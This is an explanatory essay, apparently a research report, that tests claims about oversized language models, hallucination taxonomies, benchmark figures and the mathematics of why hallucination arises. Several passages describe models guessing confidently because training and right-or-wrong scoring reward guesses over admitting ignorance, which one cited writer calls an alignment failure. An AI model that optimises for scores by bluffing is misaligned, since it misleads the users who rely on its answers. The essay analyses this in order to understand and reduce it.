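# Are large language models bigger than they need to be, and can hallucination and opacity be avoided?

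## The three claims and the background needed to test them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It does so with billions of stored numbers, which its developers set by training it on a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The models are expensive to build and run. They sometimes state falsehoods in fluent, confident prose, which is called hallucination, and even their developers struggle to explain why a model gave a particular answer. Some entrepreneurs and researchers blame all three problems on poor design, and say a better design would be small, accurate and easy to check.

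The technology columnist Robert X. Cringely made a version of that case in May 2026, in an essay called *The Permission Slip*. He wrote it as co-founder of a small company, 2Brains, which by his account has already solved hallucination by separating the part of the system that writes from the part that retrieves and verifies facts. The system runs on ordinary processors, without the graphics chips used in AI data centres. Cringely argues that building ever larger models may never cure hallucination, in which case the largest companies are paying for a cure that won't come, or may reduce it only by reaching, at enormous cost, the design that 2Brains already has and has moved to patent.

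### What the argument assumes

Both branches depend on 2Brains having solved the problem, and the public evidence for that is a benchmark score. Cringely (2026) writes in *Two brains* that on HERB, a Salesforce test, OpenAI's GPT-4o makes something up 77 times in 100, Salesforce's own system 32 times, and the 2Brains system 3 times.

The published results do not support that reading. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HERB, a benchmark built on a simulated software company with 530 employees and 39,190 messages, documents and other records. It includes 815 questions that the records can answer and 699 that they cannot. The best system tested was a GPT-4o agent that searches the records in several steps. It scored 32.96 out of 100 for the quality of its answers to the answerable questions. It recognised only 23.03%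 of the unanswerable questions and missed the other 77% or so. Cringely's 77 and 32 therefore appear to come from the same system, and the 32 is a score for answer quality, not a rate of fabrication. He explains in the same column that his 3 are refusals.

The 2Brains system may still do well on HERB, since *The Permission Slip* mentions a result more than double the published baseline, which would fit the answer-quality scale. But a low fabrication figure means little without an answer-quality figure beside it, because a system can avoid making things up by answering almost nothing. When Choubey and colleagues gave GPT-4o no access to the records, it recognised 88.70% of the unanswerable questions but scored only 4.55 on the answerable ones.

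Even if the premise holds, Cringely's two branches leave out a good deal. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that hallucination persists because training and testing reward guessing over admitting ignorance. If so, developers can reduce it by changing what they reward, without a larger model or a new architecture. In OpenAI's example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never declined. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered nearly as many correctly (22%) but declined 52%, and its wrong answers were about two thirds lower, at 26%.

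Cringely also assumes that companies invest in scale to cure hallucination. They invest in it for programming, research and many other uses, so eliminating hallucination is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify the spending. Even if larger models made fewer errors, that would not show that they had converged on the 2Brains design.

### What Amodei wrote

Cringely traces the industry's complacency to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. According to Cringely, Amodei argued there that more computing power would solve essentially every hard problem in AI and that hallucination would go away on its own.

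Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* contains neither claim. He asks what very capable AI could do for medicine, poverty and government once it exists. He explicitly sets aside when or whether it will arrive, and allows that it "might be based on a different architecture" from today's models. He never mentions hallucination. He mentions the idea that scale produces intelligence in a passage on neuroscience, where he concedes that not everyone in AI accepts it. Much of the essay is about obstacles that intelligence cannot quickly overcome, such as missing data and slow experiments.

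Amodei does hold the scaling view. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that relatively simple algorithms get better at cognitive tasks across the board when given more computation and more data. His remarks from May 2025 come closest to Cringely's "permission slip". He suspected that models hallucinate less than people do, though "in more surprising ways", according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025). He also said, in a summary by the trade publication PYMNTS, that hallucination should not count as a fundamental barrier to human-level AI. Cringely could fairly have quoted that as a reason some people worry less, but Amodei was not promising that size will remove the problem.

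Others came closer to promising an end to hallucination, but did not base this on model size. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, predicted in 2023 that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025", as Nieman Lab reported. That summer OpenAI's Sam Altman expected much progress on the problem within two years, while the linguist Emily Bender called it unfixable (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...*). In September 2025 OpenAI still described hallucination as a fundamental challenge for every large language model.

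### Three separate claims

Cringely says that the 2Brains system is about one two-hundredth the size of GPT-4o, that it cannot fabricate within its verified knowledge, and that users can inspect the wall between its two parts. Any one of these claims about size, hallucination and auditing could be true even if the other two were false.

The size claim is that models are larger than their tasks need. Evidence that a smaller model matches a larger one on the same test of a specific task supports this claim, while a steady loss of knowledge or skill as size falls, with training held equal, weakens it. Showing that models can be smaller would not show whether hallucination can be avoided, since a small model can generate a fictitious court case as fluently as a large one.

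The hallucination claim is that a system can avoid stating falsehoods and remain useful. Good evidence would be a system whose false answers fall close to zero on questions its builder did not choose, while it still answers most of what it could answer before. A proof that any system that answers at all must sometimes err would weaken the claim, as would trials in which false answers fell only when correct ones fell too. The claim does not require a small model. The startup Resect AI, for example, keeps large language models and intervenes in their internal workings, according to GeekWire.

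The auditing claim is that today's models are hard to check because of avoidable design choices. One could test it by planting a known fault in an ordinary model and in a redesigned or smaller one, then comparing how quickly reviewers find it. If they did no better with the redesigned or smaller model, that would count against the claim. Some companies make only this one of the three claims. Guide Labs, for example, raised $9.3 million to build systems that people can understand and debug.

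A smaller model is probably somewhat easier to audit. "I'd rather try to understand a million parameters than a billion parameters," the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake says in *When It Comes to AI Models, Bigger Isn't Always Better*, a late 2023 article in Scientific American. The article adds that tracing cause and effect is often still difficult in small models. Even when an answer can be traced to its source, it may be false. If a clerk enters the wrong allergy in a patient's database record, a program that copies the entry will give a wrong answer with a perfect record of where it came from.

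### Parameters, tokens and training

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a model's size is its number of parameters. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. To produce text, the model turns the tokens so far into lists of numbers and passes these through many layers of arithmetic that use the parameters. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

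Token counts from different developers may not be directly comparable, because developers split text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training on about 12.5 trillion tokens, some of which span several words. The same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens under any of the other schemes its developers compared.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous collection of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. If the model assigned probability *p* to the actual next token, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true. OpenAI points out that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns only from examples of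 fluent language. Pretraining produces a base model.

Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers train it on examples of good responses, or use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that score well. This stage strongly affects when a model says "I don't know", so two models of the same size, built from the same base, can hallucinate at very different rates.

In a dense model, the simplest design, every parameter is used to produce every token. A mixture of experts divides much of the model into many sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component chooses a few of them for each token. Its total parameters are all the numbers it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses for any one token, so anyone who calls such a model bloated needs to specify which count they mean. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion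 total parameters and 104 billion active ones, and it selects 16 of 896 experts for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The number of active parameters largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires, and the total number largely determines how much memory the model needs. At four bits each, 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes.

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a dense model and a mixture of experts trained on the same quantity of text. The mixture stores nearly four times as many parameters as the dense model but uses fewer than half as many per token. The table compares both with Moonshot's earlier and far larger model, described in *Kimi K2* (2025).

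| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4, dense | 8.59 billion | 8.59 billion | 10.5 trillion | about 1,220 |
| LLM-jp-4, mixture of experts | 32.14 billion | 3.83 billion | 10.5 trillion | about 330 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | about 15 |

### Four meanings of "too large"

In statistics, a model is too large when it has more adjustable numbers (parameters) than the data can determine, so that many different settings fit equally well. Even Kimi K2 was trained on about 15 tokens per parameter, and the dense LLM-jp-4 model on more than a thousand (last column of the table). By this measure, none of the three models is too large. The measure is rough, because texts repeat one another and tokens vary in how much information they carry, but the claim that language models have more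 parameters than data is false for these three.

A model might also be too large in the sense that engineers can remove part of it after training. Scientific American mentions analyses in which researchers cut large models by as much as 60% and kept performance in some areas. Such a cut can still damage other abilities that nobody tested. The removed parameters may also have helped during training, so the result does not show that engineers could have trained the smaller model from the start. Storing each parameter in fewer bits shrinks the file but does not reduce the number of parameters.

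The easiest version of the size claim to defend is that a model can be larger than one narrow task needs. A chatbot in a refrigerator needs to know about food but not programming. The startup Oumi built an 8-billion-parameter model just to detect hallucinations and says it outperforms some leading large models at that job, according to SiliconANGLE's *Oumi releases small-parameter hallucination detection model to open source* (2025).

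Cringely (2026) makes the commercial case in *The market behind the wall*, estimating that two thirds of the questions businesses put to AI are lookups, such as a refund policy or a quarter's revenue, which an ordinary database could answer. The estimate is the company's own. HERB suggests that many business questions are more complicated than they look. To name the customer with the most unresolved bugs, for example, a system must gather reports from several places and exclude those already fixed. When Choubey and colleagues gave models exactly the records each question required, GPT-4o still scored only 61.73 out of 100 and the best model they tested scored 85.76, so finding the facts was only part of the difficulty.

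The most ambitious meaning is that a model is larger than its whole range of uses requires. Showing this would take a much smaller model that does everything the large one does, including answering obscure questions and handling unusual requests that few tests cover. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's idea of a small "cognitive core", which reasons well and looks up most facts, is a proposal of this kind. A new small model that beats an old large one is weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows only that the old model was larger than today's methods require. The same methods might do better still at the larger size.

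Cringely's ratio of one to two hundred fits none of these meanings neatly. Outsiders cannot check the figure because OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's parameter count. Also, if a system keeps its facts in a separate store, the model's parameter count leaves out part of the system's size.

### Who gains from each answer

Cringely is open about his stake. He tells readers that his earlier columns on hallucination "were the argument for something specific", namely his company, whose design he plans to license across the industry. He writes that whoever moves lookups off graphics chips will own a "tollbooth". Investors have put larger sums into similar pitches. Scaled Cognition, which says that developers must design reliability in from the start, raised $100 million at a reported valuation of about $750 million, according to *Scaled Cognition raises $100M led by Khosla* (Dina, 2026).

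The companies on the other side sell large models, the chips that run them and the data centers that house them. Moonshot AI uses size as a selling point, advertising that its models were the largest open ones available for nine of the twelve months before Kimi K3. Axios, in *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), reported that AI makers could do more to limit hallucination but were putting speed and scale first. OpenAI also has an interest in its own explanation, since blaming how the whole field scores its tests shifts some of the responsibility away from its product. Still, in OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, one of its own models has the worst error rate, 75%.

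## What counts as a hallucination: definitions and taxonomies

A hallucination is a fluent statement, presented as fact, that is false or unsupported by the source the model was working from. These are two different faults, and researchers have argued for years about how to separate them. The distinction affects claims such as Cringely's that the 2Brains system cannot fabricate within its verified knowledge. Even if he is right, the system might still misreport a contract that a customer uploads.

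An invented example shows the difficulty. A user pastes an appeal court's ruling into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The court threw out a verdict against a trucking company and ordered a new trial, but the summary says the court upheld it. The summary adds that the judge who wrote the ruling joined the court in 2011, which is true but not in the ruling. It also cites *Harlow v. Dunmore Freight* as a similar decision, but no such case exists. A lawyer would want to catch the wrong outcome and the invented case, but might find the date useful.

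### Errors against a source

The term entered language research through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination in summaries. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document, while an extrinsic one adds material that nobody could infer from it. The study's annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four computer systems and by the BBC's own journalists, and found hallucinations in more than 70% of them. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. The four systems were far weaker than current models, so these rates are out of date, but the distinction is still used.

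*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination that became standard. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article says that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary says 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is one that the source neither supports nor contradicts. It can therefore be true, so the category includes accurate additions as well as invented ones.

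Whether adding correct information that is not in the source is a fault depends on the task. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions when they make a summary better. One system in their study correctly identified a London mayoral election as the 2016 one, a detail missing from the article. Ji and colleagues report that other researchers are more cautious, because readers cannot verify such additions from the source. They also find more tolerance for these additions in open conversation than in summaries.

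### Errors against the world

A chatbot often answers without a source document that it could contradict. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides hallucinations into errors of factuality and errors of faithfulness. Some factuality errors conflict with known facts, such as crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone. Others are fabrications, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger". Faithfulness errors depart from the user's instructions, from the supplied text or from the answer's own logic. The 2011 date has no obvious place in this scheme, because it is true and contradicts nothing, unless an instruction to summarise also forbids adding information.

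The faithfulness category is broad. It includes answering "Paris" when asked to translate a question about France's capital into Spanish, and deriving x = 3 from 2x = 8. *HalluScan* (2026) puts ignored instructions in a separate class. Under the scheme in *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), even a true statement is a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it. Cossio's *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) also lists defamation and nonsensical replies. If hallucination is defined this broadly, almost any improvement to a model would reduce it.

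### HalluLens and the training data

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that shares several authors with the Ji survey, keeps the terms intrinsic and extrinsic but redefines them. An extrinsic hallucination is now output inconsistent with the model's training data, and an intrinsic one is output inconsistent with the input. *HalluLens* treats whether a statement is true of the world as a separate question, which it calls factuality.

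Bang and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it is given, whether or not the answer is true. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and a user asks it in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. "Tokyo" is wrong but matches the training data, so it is not a hallucination. Now suppose a document places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. "Paris" is true, but it is a hallucination because it contradicts the document. The researchers separate hallucination from factual error because the remedies differ. Declining to answer prevents hallucination without adding knowledge, while supplying documents adds knowledge, so a single score would not show which problem had improved.

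The definition is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom inspect training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in. To test models on material they cannot have seen, they ask about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Under this definition, a falsehood copied from the web also does not count as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, so a model that never hallucinated could still repeat popular myths.

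In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of error, in which a model's output conflicts with the prompt, the training text or the facts of the world. They warn that reducing one kind may increase another. For example, if a user's question misstates the law, an answer that stays faithful to the question will misstate it too.

### Taxonomies since late 2025

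Liu and colleagues argue that earlier definitions differ only in choices that evaluators usually leave unstated: what reference determines whether a claim is true, how much of that reference the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. They imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and then, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no address. The reply is wrong judged against the supplied text but right judged against the real world. A claim is a hallucination only if it is false according to the chosen reference, and claims that the reference cannot settle are "unknown". The invented case is unknown if the ruling is the only reference, but false if the reference also includes a database of decided cases.

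Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, classify a model's wrong answers by whether rewording the question brings out the right answer and whether the model voices doubt. If at least one equivalent wording brings out the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". If none does and the model never voices doubt, it is a "confabulation". If none does but the model voices doubt under some wording, they do not call the error a hallucination. About ten paraphrases are enough to give stable labels. They also audited 91 papers on hallucination and found that only 35% defined it as confident error. Of 24 lead authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so.

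Their scheme has a weakness for judging products, because it doesn't count a confident falsehood given to a user as a hallucination if the model expresses doubt when the prompt is worded differently. In their tests of two small models, adding one wording that invited "I don't know" cut the share of errors classed as confabulations from 36% to 4%.

Other recent schemes sort by cause or by mechanism. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) sorts hallucinations into overlapping groups by the stage at which they arise (data, training or use). *HalluWorld* (2026) uses games and other simulated settings to separate failures of perception, memory, causality and uncertainty. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) converts questions and answers into points in a mathematical space and classifies errors by position. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) raises the more basic objection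 that most taxonomies give the same label to a hedged error that the reader ignores and a confident one that the reader acts on.

### Real sources, wrong claims

Legal researchers tend to pay more attention than general taxonomies do to hallucinations in which the source is real but does not support the claim. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) separates citing Article 1300 of a civil code that has only 1,260 articles from citing a real article and misdescribing it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives a subtler case, in which a user who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. The model answers yes and cites a real rule that sets a 30-day limit, but another part of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. This answer would pass a check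 that the citation exists and is on topic.

Such errors appear in court alongside fabrications. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York court fined lawyers $5,000 in 2023 over a filing prepared with ChatGPT. The case's entry in Charlotin's online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabrications of case law and seven misrepresentations.

*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) offers a simpler test that labels each claim about a decision as Supported, Refuted or Not Found. The table applies this test and five of the other schemes to the summary of the trucking case.

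| Scheme | "The court upheld the verdict" | The true 2011 date | The invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Huang and colleagues | Faithfulness error | No clear class | Factuality error |
| Bang and colleagues | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic and extrinsic |
| *When Citations Mislead?* | Refuted | Not Found | Not Found |
| Liu and colleagues, with the ruling as sole reference | Hallucination | Unknown | Unknown |
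| Kim and colleagues | Depends on rewording | Correct | Depends on rewording |

The date is extrinsic in the first row but intrinsic in the third because Bang and colleagues, writing about summaries, class anything absent from the source as intrinsic. Under other schemes, the date is not an error. A developer who deletes every unsupported sentence would improve on Ji's measure but might see no change on Kim's. A vendor who checks a summary only against the ruling could report no hallucination even though the summary cites an imaginary case. A buyer therefore learns little from the claim "We removed hallucination" until the vendor specifies the kind of hallucination and the reference used.

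### Neighbouring errors

Reasoning errors are the hardest to separate from hallucinations. Huang and colleagues count an algebra mistake as a hallucination. For computer code, *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) classifies errors by whether a perfect debugger could fix the program without replacing what it relies on. By this test, a loop that runs one step too far is an ordinary error, while importing a package that nobody published is a hallucination. Even the largest model tested in the paper invents packages. Some cases fall in between. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes models that choose a wrong answer even though they get the relevant facts right when asked about them separately.

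Researchers also disagree about whether outdated knowledge counts as hallucination. Huang and colleagues include it, but Bang and colleagues do not. If a higher court reinstated the verdict last month, even a perfect summary of the ruling would mislead a reader about the law today. It makes sense to count outdated answers when measuring harm, but to separate them when choosing a fix, because the model needs newer documents to correct them.

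In deception, the system purposely produces a false belief in someone while holding information to the contrary. Hallucination requires no such purpose. Liu and colleagues also exclude cases where a model may register its own uncertainty but training has taught it to sound confident. That exclusion is hard to apply, because the text can look the same either way and their formal definition counts any false claim as a hallucination. It would also exclude many of the confident guesses that OpenAI considers central to the problem.

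Fiction on request is the easy case, because nobody presents it as fact. *Harlow v. Dunmore Freight* would do no harm in a novel.

### Saying "I don't know"

Abstention means declining to answer, or admitting ignorance, instead of guessing. It can prevent a false statement without supplying the true one. A model that refused to summarise any ruling would avoid all three faults in the example, but it would be useless.

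Scoring therefore has to give abstention some value without making it the best strategy. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) awards one point for an abstention, up to three for a correct answer and none for an answer that gets the whole subject wrong. Taranukhin and Shwartz treat abstention as one of several proper responses. A legal assistant can also narrow its answer, ask for a missing fact, warn the user or correct a false premise. In the appeal example, "60 days, because a federal agency is a party" is more useful than a refusal.

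### The word itself

Psychologists use "hallucination" for a perception without a stimulus, and Ji and colleagues defend borrowing the word because hallucinated text also seems real. Computer vision researchers once used it positively, for software that filled in missing detail in an image. Many researchers now want another term. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% preferred "fabrication". Others prefer "confabulation", the clinical word for false accounts that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive. Liu and colleagues think "hallucination" is too entrenched to replace.

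The blogger Scott Alexander makes a different objection in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, on Astral Codex Ten. He compares the model to a student who knows nothing about the cotton gin but writes a confident essay about it in case some of it is right. Most students would be too embarrassed to do this, but embarrassment doesn't stop a model, and training has rewarded its lucky guesses. Alexander first wanted to call these statements lies, but friends talked him out of it because the model has no better answer to conceal.

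Alexander thinks the choice of word affects how people judge AI. Critics cite "hallucinations" as proof that models are mindless pattern-matchers, whereas calling the behaviour guessing likens it to something people do. He sees it as a failure of alignment, in which the model does what training rewarded instead of what its users want.

His account explains the invented case well, but it explains the wrong outcome less well, because the model had been given the ruling and did not need to guess. He also overstates his case when he writes that training does not punish wrong guesses. Pretraining heavily penalizes a model that puts nearly all its probability on a wrong name, although the model must always predict something. His description better fits the right-or-wrong scoring that OpenAI blames.

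No single remedy works for every kind of hallucination. Retrieval, as Liu and colleagues point out, changes the model's input, so it does little when the model misinterprets a document it already has. Kim and colleagues found that methods supplying outside knowledge corrected about a fifth of confabulations, while most other methods corrected almost none. The table shows which remedies could work in principle.

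| Kind of hallucination | Remedy that could reach it |
|---|---|
| Contradicts the supplied source | Compare each claim with the source |
| True, but not in the source | Delete it, or retrieve a document that supports it |
| Invented case, package or other entity | Look the name up in a register, or abstain |
| Real source that does not support the claim | Have an expert check the passage, its scope and its date |
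| False, but right under another wording | Reword the question, or compare several answers |
| False under every wording | Retrieve the missing fact, train further, or abstain |
| Outdated, where the definition includes it | Retrieve current documents |

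## Mathematical results on whether hallucination can be avoided

In May 2025 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of one of them, the theorist Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. OpenAI, where Kalai works, published the exchange in a paper on why such errors arise. Other theorists have tried to prove that no computer program can avoid them entirely. The mathematics is sound, but its scope is narrower than the papers' titles suggest, and its consequences differ for a base model, a post-trained model and a complete product.

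### Calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is also calibrated.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, apply calibration to language models. They group statements that a model produces with roughly equal probability. The model is calibrated if the statements in each group are, on average, as common in real text as in the model's output. They assess calibration on statements instead of tokens because one fact can be worded in many ways. Trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, were calibrated word by word but still wrote mostly gibberish.

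Calibration in this sense concerns how often a model makes a statement, not whether it expresses uncertainty about it. No theorem rules out a chatbot that gives a date and adds that the date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. That answer would sound odd, but it would not be a hallucination.

Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because the training penalty is smallest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in real text. This is consistent with OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy and the match got worse after reinforcement learning. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports that larger models tend to be better calibrated, but its evidence is that they are more accurate and less uncertain, which is a looser property than calibration as Kalai and Vempala define it. If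 the finding carries over to their definition, a larger base model fits the conditions of their theorem better than a small one.

### Facts seen once

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody could work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is that a woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. The theorem assumes ideal conditions: the training text is entirely true, the world doesn't change, each document holds at most one such fact, and no prompt misleads the model.

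Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, perhaps because the only source is an obituary. The rest repeat the birthdays of better-known people. By a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of birthday statements in text the model has not seen will be about people whose birthdays are new to it, the same as the share that occurred only once in training. The reasoning is that when many items in a sample have appeared only once, there are probably many others that have not appeared yet.

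A calibrated model must match real text, so about 20% of the birthdays it generates must also be ones that were not in its training data. For each of these people, the training data doesn't favor any of the 365 possible dates, so the model will be wrong 364 times in 365. About 20 of every 100 birthdays it generates will therefore be false, even though its training data contained no false ones.

The exact bound in the 2024 paper, which holds with at least 99% probability over training sets, is:

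hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ plausible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

where *n* is the number of training documents. For lunches the third term is negligible, because there are vastly more lunches that nobody ate than lunches somebody did. For birthdays it ruins the bound: 300/364 is 0.82, which is far more than 0.20. The 2025 paper from OpenAI fixes this. Its version also allows for prompts and for training text that includes "I don't know", and it reads:

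error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − miscalibration

where *N* is the number of training examples. With 100 million birthday statements and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is 18.0%. With only one million it drops to 7.7%, because chance plays a larger part. The same theorem has an upper half: some calibrated method errs on no more than about 20.1% in the case of 100 million statements, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum.

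Neither formula has a term for the number of parameters. More training text does not necessarily help either, because, as Kalai and Vempala point out, in many collections the share of items that occur exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

The theorem sets no minimum hallucination rate for facts that appear repeatedly in the training data, or for systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can get right by learning a rule. Books and articles usually appear in several places, such as catalogues, CVs and other people's references, so the theorem does not explain why models invent them. The same is probably true of most court decisions, because later decisions cite them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may invent references because of limited capacity, since their parameters have to store so much else. If so, larger models and models that consult a database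 should invent fewer references.

Kalai and Vempala's result also does not cover errors about a source the model has been given. If a program can compare a summary with the ruling it summarises, it can discard inaccurate summaries, and Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why such errors must occur. They also write that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", because post-training can reduce hallucination, though it makes the model less calibrated.

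### From judging statements to writing them

OpenAI's 2025 paper, by Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, extends the argument from arbitrary facts to errors of every kind. A version appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Its central idea is that a program able to write only valid statements could also be used to judge whether a statement is valid, so writing only valid statements is at least as hard as judging them.

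To make this exact, divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Let err be the probability that the base model writes something from *E*. Now set an exam called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random from *E*. The model becomes a judge through a simple rule: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise reject it. Let err_iiv be the share of exam items that this judge gets wrong. Then:

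err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in real text.

The short proof considers the judge's two possible mistakes, which are accepting an error and rejecting a valid statement. The model writes each accepted error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice the error's weight of 1/(2|*E*|) on the exam, hence the factor of 2. If real text often contains statements that the judge rejects, a calibrated model must also write rejected statements often. Each of these has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the valid ones can make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's output. The other rejected statements it writes are errors.

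Birthdays show how tight the inequality can be. For 1,000 people whose birthdays the model never saw, with 365 possible dates each, there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. The model has no information favoring any date, so it gives each of the 365,000 statements the same probability, just under the threshold of 1 in 364,000. The judge therefore rejects them all and gets half the exam wrong. By the inequality, err is at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's true error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

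The result is meaningful only if δ is small, and OpenAI argues that ordinary training makes it small. If a model gives the accepted statements too little probability in total, scaling all of those probabilities up by a constant would reduce the training penalty, so training had stopped too early. An auditor can also estimate δ directly by comparing samples of training text with samples of the model's output.

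This derivation doesn't depend on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, or on predicting one word at a time. That counts against the view that models state falsehoods only because of how they are built. Design does matter for some errors, however, and the paper accounts for these too. If no model of a given type can judge a class of statements well, every model of that type will make mistakes in writing them. A trigram model, for example, uses only the words "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time when "she" and "he" are equally common. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, partly because it reads tokens such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one. The better design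 corrected the error, as Cringely would wish, but reasoning cannot supply a birthday that the model never read.

### When guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about all such birthdays. According to OpenAI, whether it does depends on how tests are scored.

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. OpenAI proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

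With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints it as 2, a slip that would put the break-even point at two thirds.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score, right-or-wrong | Expected score, 3-point penalty | Best choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | Answer |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | Abstain |
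| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 | Abstain |

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a guess never scores below zero, so a model that guesses every birthday it doesn't know will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance. OpenAI examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong scoring and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. People respond to the same incentive, and some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers.

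Stating the threshold also means that a single model can score best under every penalty, by adjusting how often it answers. If a test deducts points without saying how many, a model that answers less often will do better under some penalties, and one that answers more often will do better under others. A model could also give a vaguer answer that it has high confidence in, such as "in autumn" instead of a date.

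The scoring argument is mathematically trivial, as OpenAI acknowledges. It proves what a model should do to maximise its score, but only trials that change the reward can measure how much of the hallucination in any released model comes from optimising for scores.

### Proofs that every program must fail

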